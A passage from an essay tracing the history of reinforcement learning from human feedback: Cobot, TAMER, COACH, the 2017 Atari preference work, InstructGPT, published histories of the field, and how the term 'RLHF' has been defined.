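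The problem of judges trying to guide the agent returned in the 2018 Atari project. Thomaz and Breazeal had warned about this kind of behaviour years earlier.

### Rewards from many users

Cobot's closest successors are the chatbots that companies train on users' ratings. But the citations in the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues lead to research on translation and dialogue, including a study of whether user feedback could improve machine translation, a chatbot that kept learning from conversations after its release, and Natasha Jaques's work on implicit preferences in dialogue. Implicit preferences seem much like Cobot's hugs, but these citations alone don't establish whether any of the projects drew on Cobot.

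The question of whose rewards should count, which Cobot's designers had built their system around, came back separately. Leike and colleagues call it the "preference payload" and leave it out of their paper, pointing readers to work on social choice, the theory of how groups combine individual preferences. The question does not arise in their proposal because it concerns one agent and one user.

In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that a company training one assistant for everybody has to decide whose preferences to include and how to weigh them. They mention personalised models as one possible answer, but warn that these raise a further question about which values a model may adopt. Cobot had a personalised policy for each user in 2000, but that question didn't arise because it could only do things like start roll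 calls and talk about sport.

### How published histories tell the story

Lambert and colleagues begin with *The Port Royal Logic* (1662), which advised readers to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how likely it is. They continue through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain to the control engineering of the 1950s and 1960s, from which reinforcement learning took much of its mathematics. They aim to find assumptions that RLHF inherited, such as the belief that all of people's preferences can be measured, or that a higher score always means better behaviour.

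Such assumptions are fairly safe when an engineer wants a machine to use as little energy as possible, because that goal has a clear optimum, but a model of people's preferences is not guaranteed to have one. Lambert and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward function, whereas people's preferences constantly drift. Cobot's designers had reached the same conclusion from their falling reward curves.

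This history explains well why engineers found it natural to compress human judgment into one number, but it is less useful for tracing who learned from whom. Its account of early RLHF cites two works from 2017, the Atari paper and the survey that Akrour and Fürnkranz helped to write. It also makes a small mistake in describing Ziegler's reward model as trained for general language benchmarks and crediting Stiennon's later project with the turn to summarisation. Two of Ziegler's four tasks were already summarisation.

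The 2023 survey by Kaufmann and colleagues starts from preference-based reinforcement learning and counts the Cobot experiment among the early forms of RLHF. Its account more closely matches the influences that Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, so it is the better guide to which early ideas influenced later work.

TAMER appeared in 2008 and COACH became public in January 2017, but they are easy to mistake for contemporaries because Leike and colleagues present them side by side as the two main myopic algorithms. COACH preceded the Atari paper by only five months, so it is more a parallel development than an ancestor of modern RLHF. Deep TAMER followed in September 2017, too late to influence the Atari work.

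### What the name "RLHF" leaves out

The field has changed its name several times. Knox and Stone wrote about "interactive shaping" in 2009, and Fürnkranz and colleagues about "preference-based reinforcement learning" in 2012. The 2017 paper has "human preferences" in its title. Leike and colleagues used "reward modeling", and Ziegler and colleagues used "reward learning". By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were using "RLHF", and they applied that name to the 2017 paper too.

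A year later, Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as a specific procedure that fits a reward model to people's preferences and then trains a language model against it with reinforcement learning. By that definition, COACH is not RLHF because it has no reward model, and TAMER is not because it doesn't plan for later rewards. Direct preference optimisation doesn't qualify either, although it learns from the same comparisons.

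Lambert and colleagues define RLHF much more broadly, as a set of techniques that use human feedback to avoid designing a complex reward function. Cobot would easily fit that definition. They also observe that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward function from someone's behaviour, although this is closely related to learning one from their judgments. They attribute the omission mainly to the engineering route that led to a stable version of RLHF.

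The narrow meaning of "RLHF" is convenient for engineers comparing two ways to train a chat model. But a researcher who searches only for that term will miss many of the experiments on how people use a reward button, because those experiments were published under older names.
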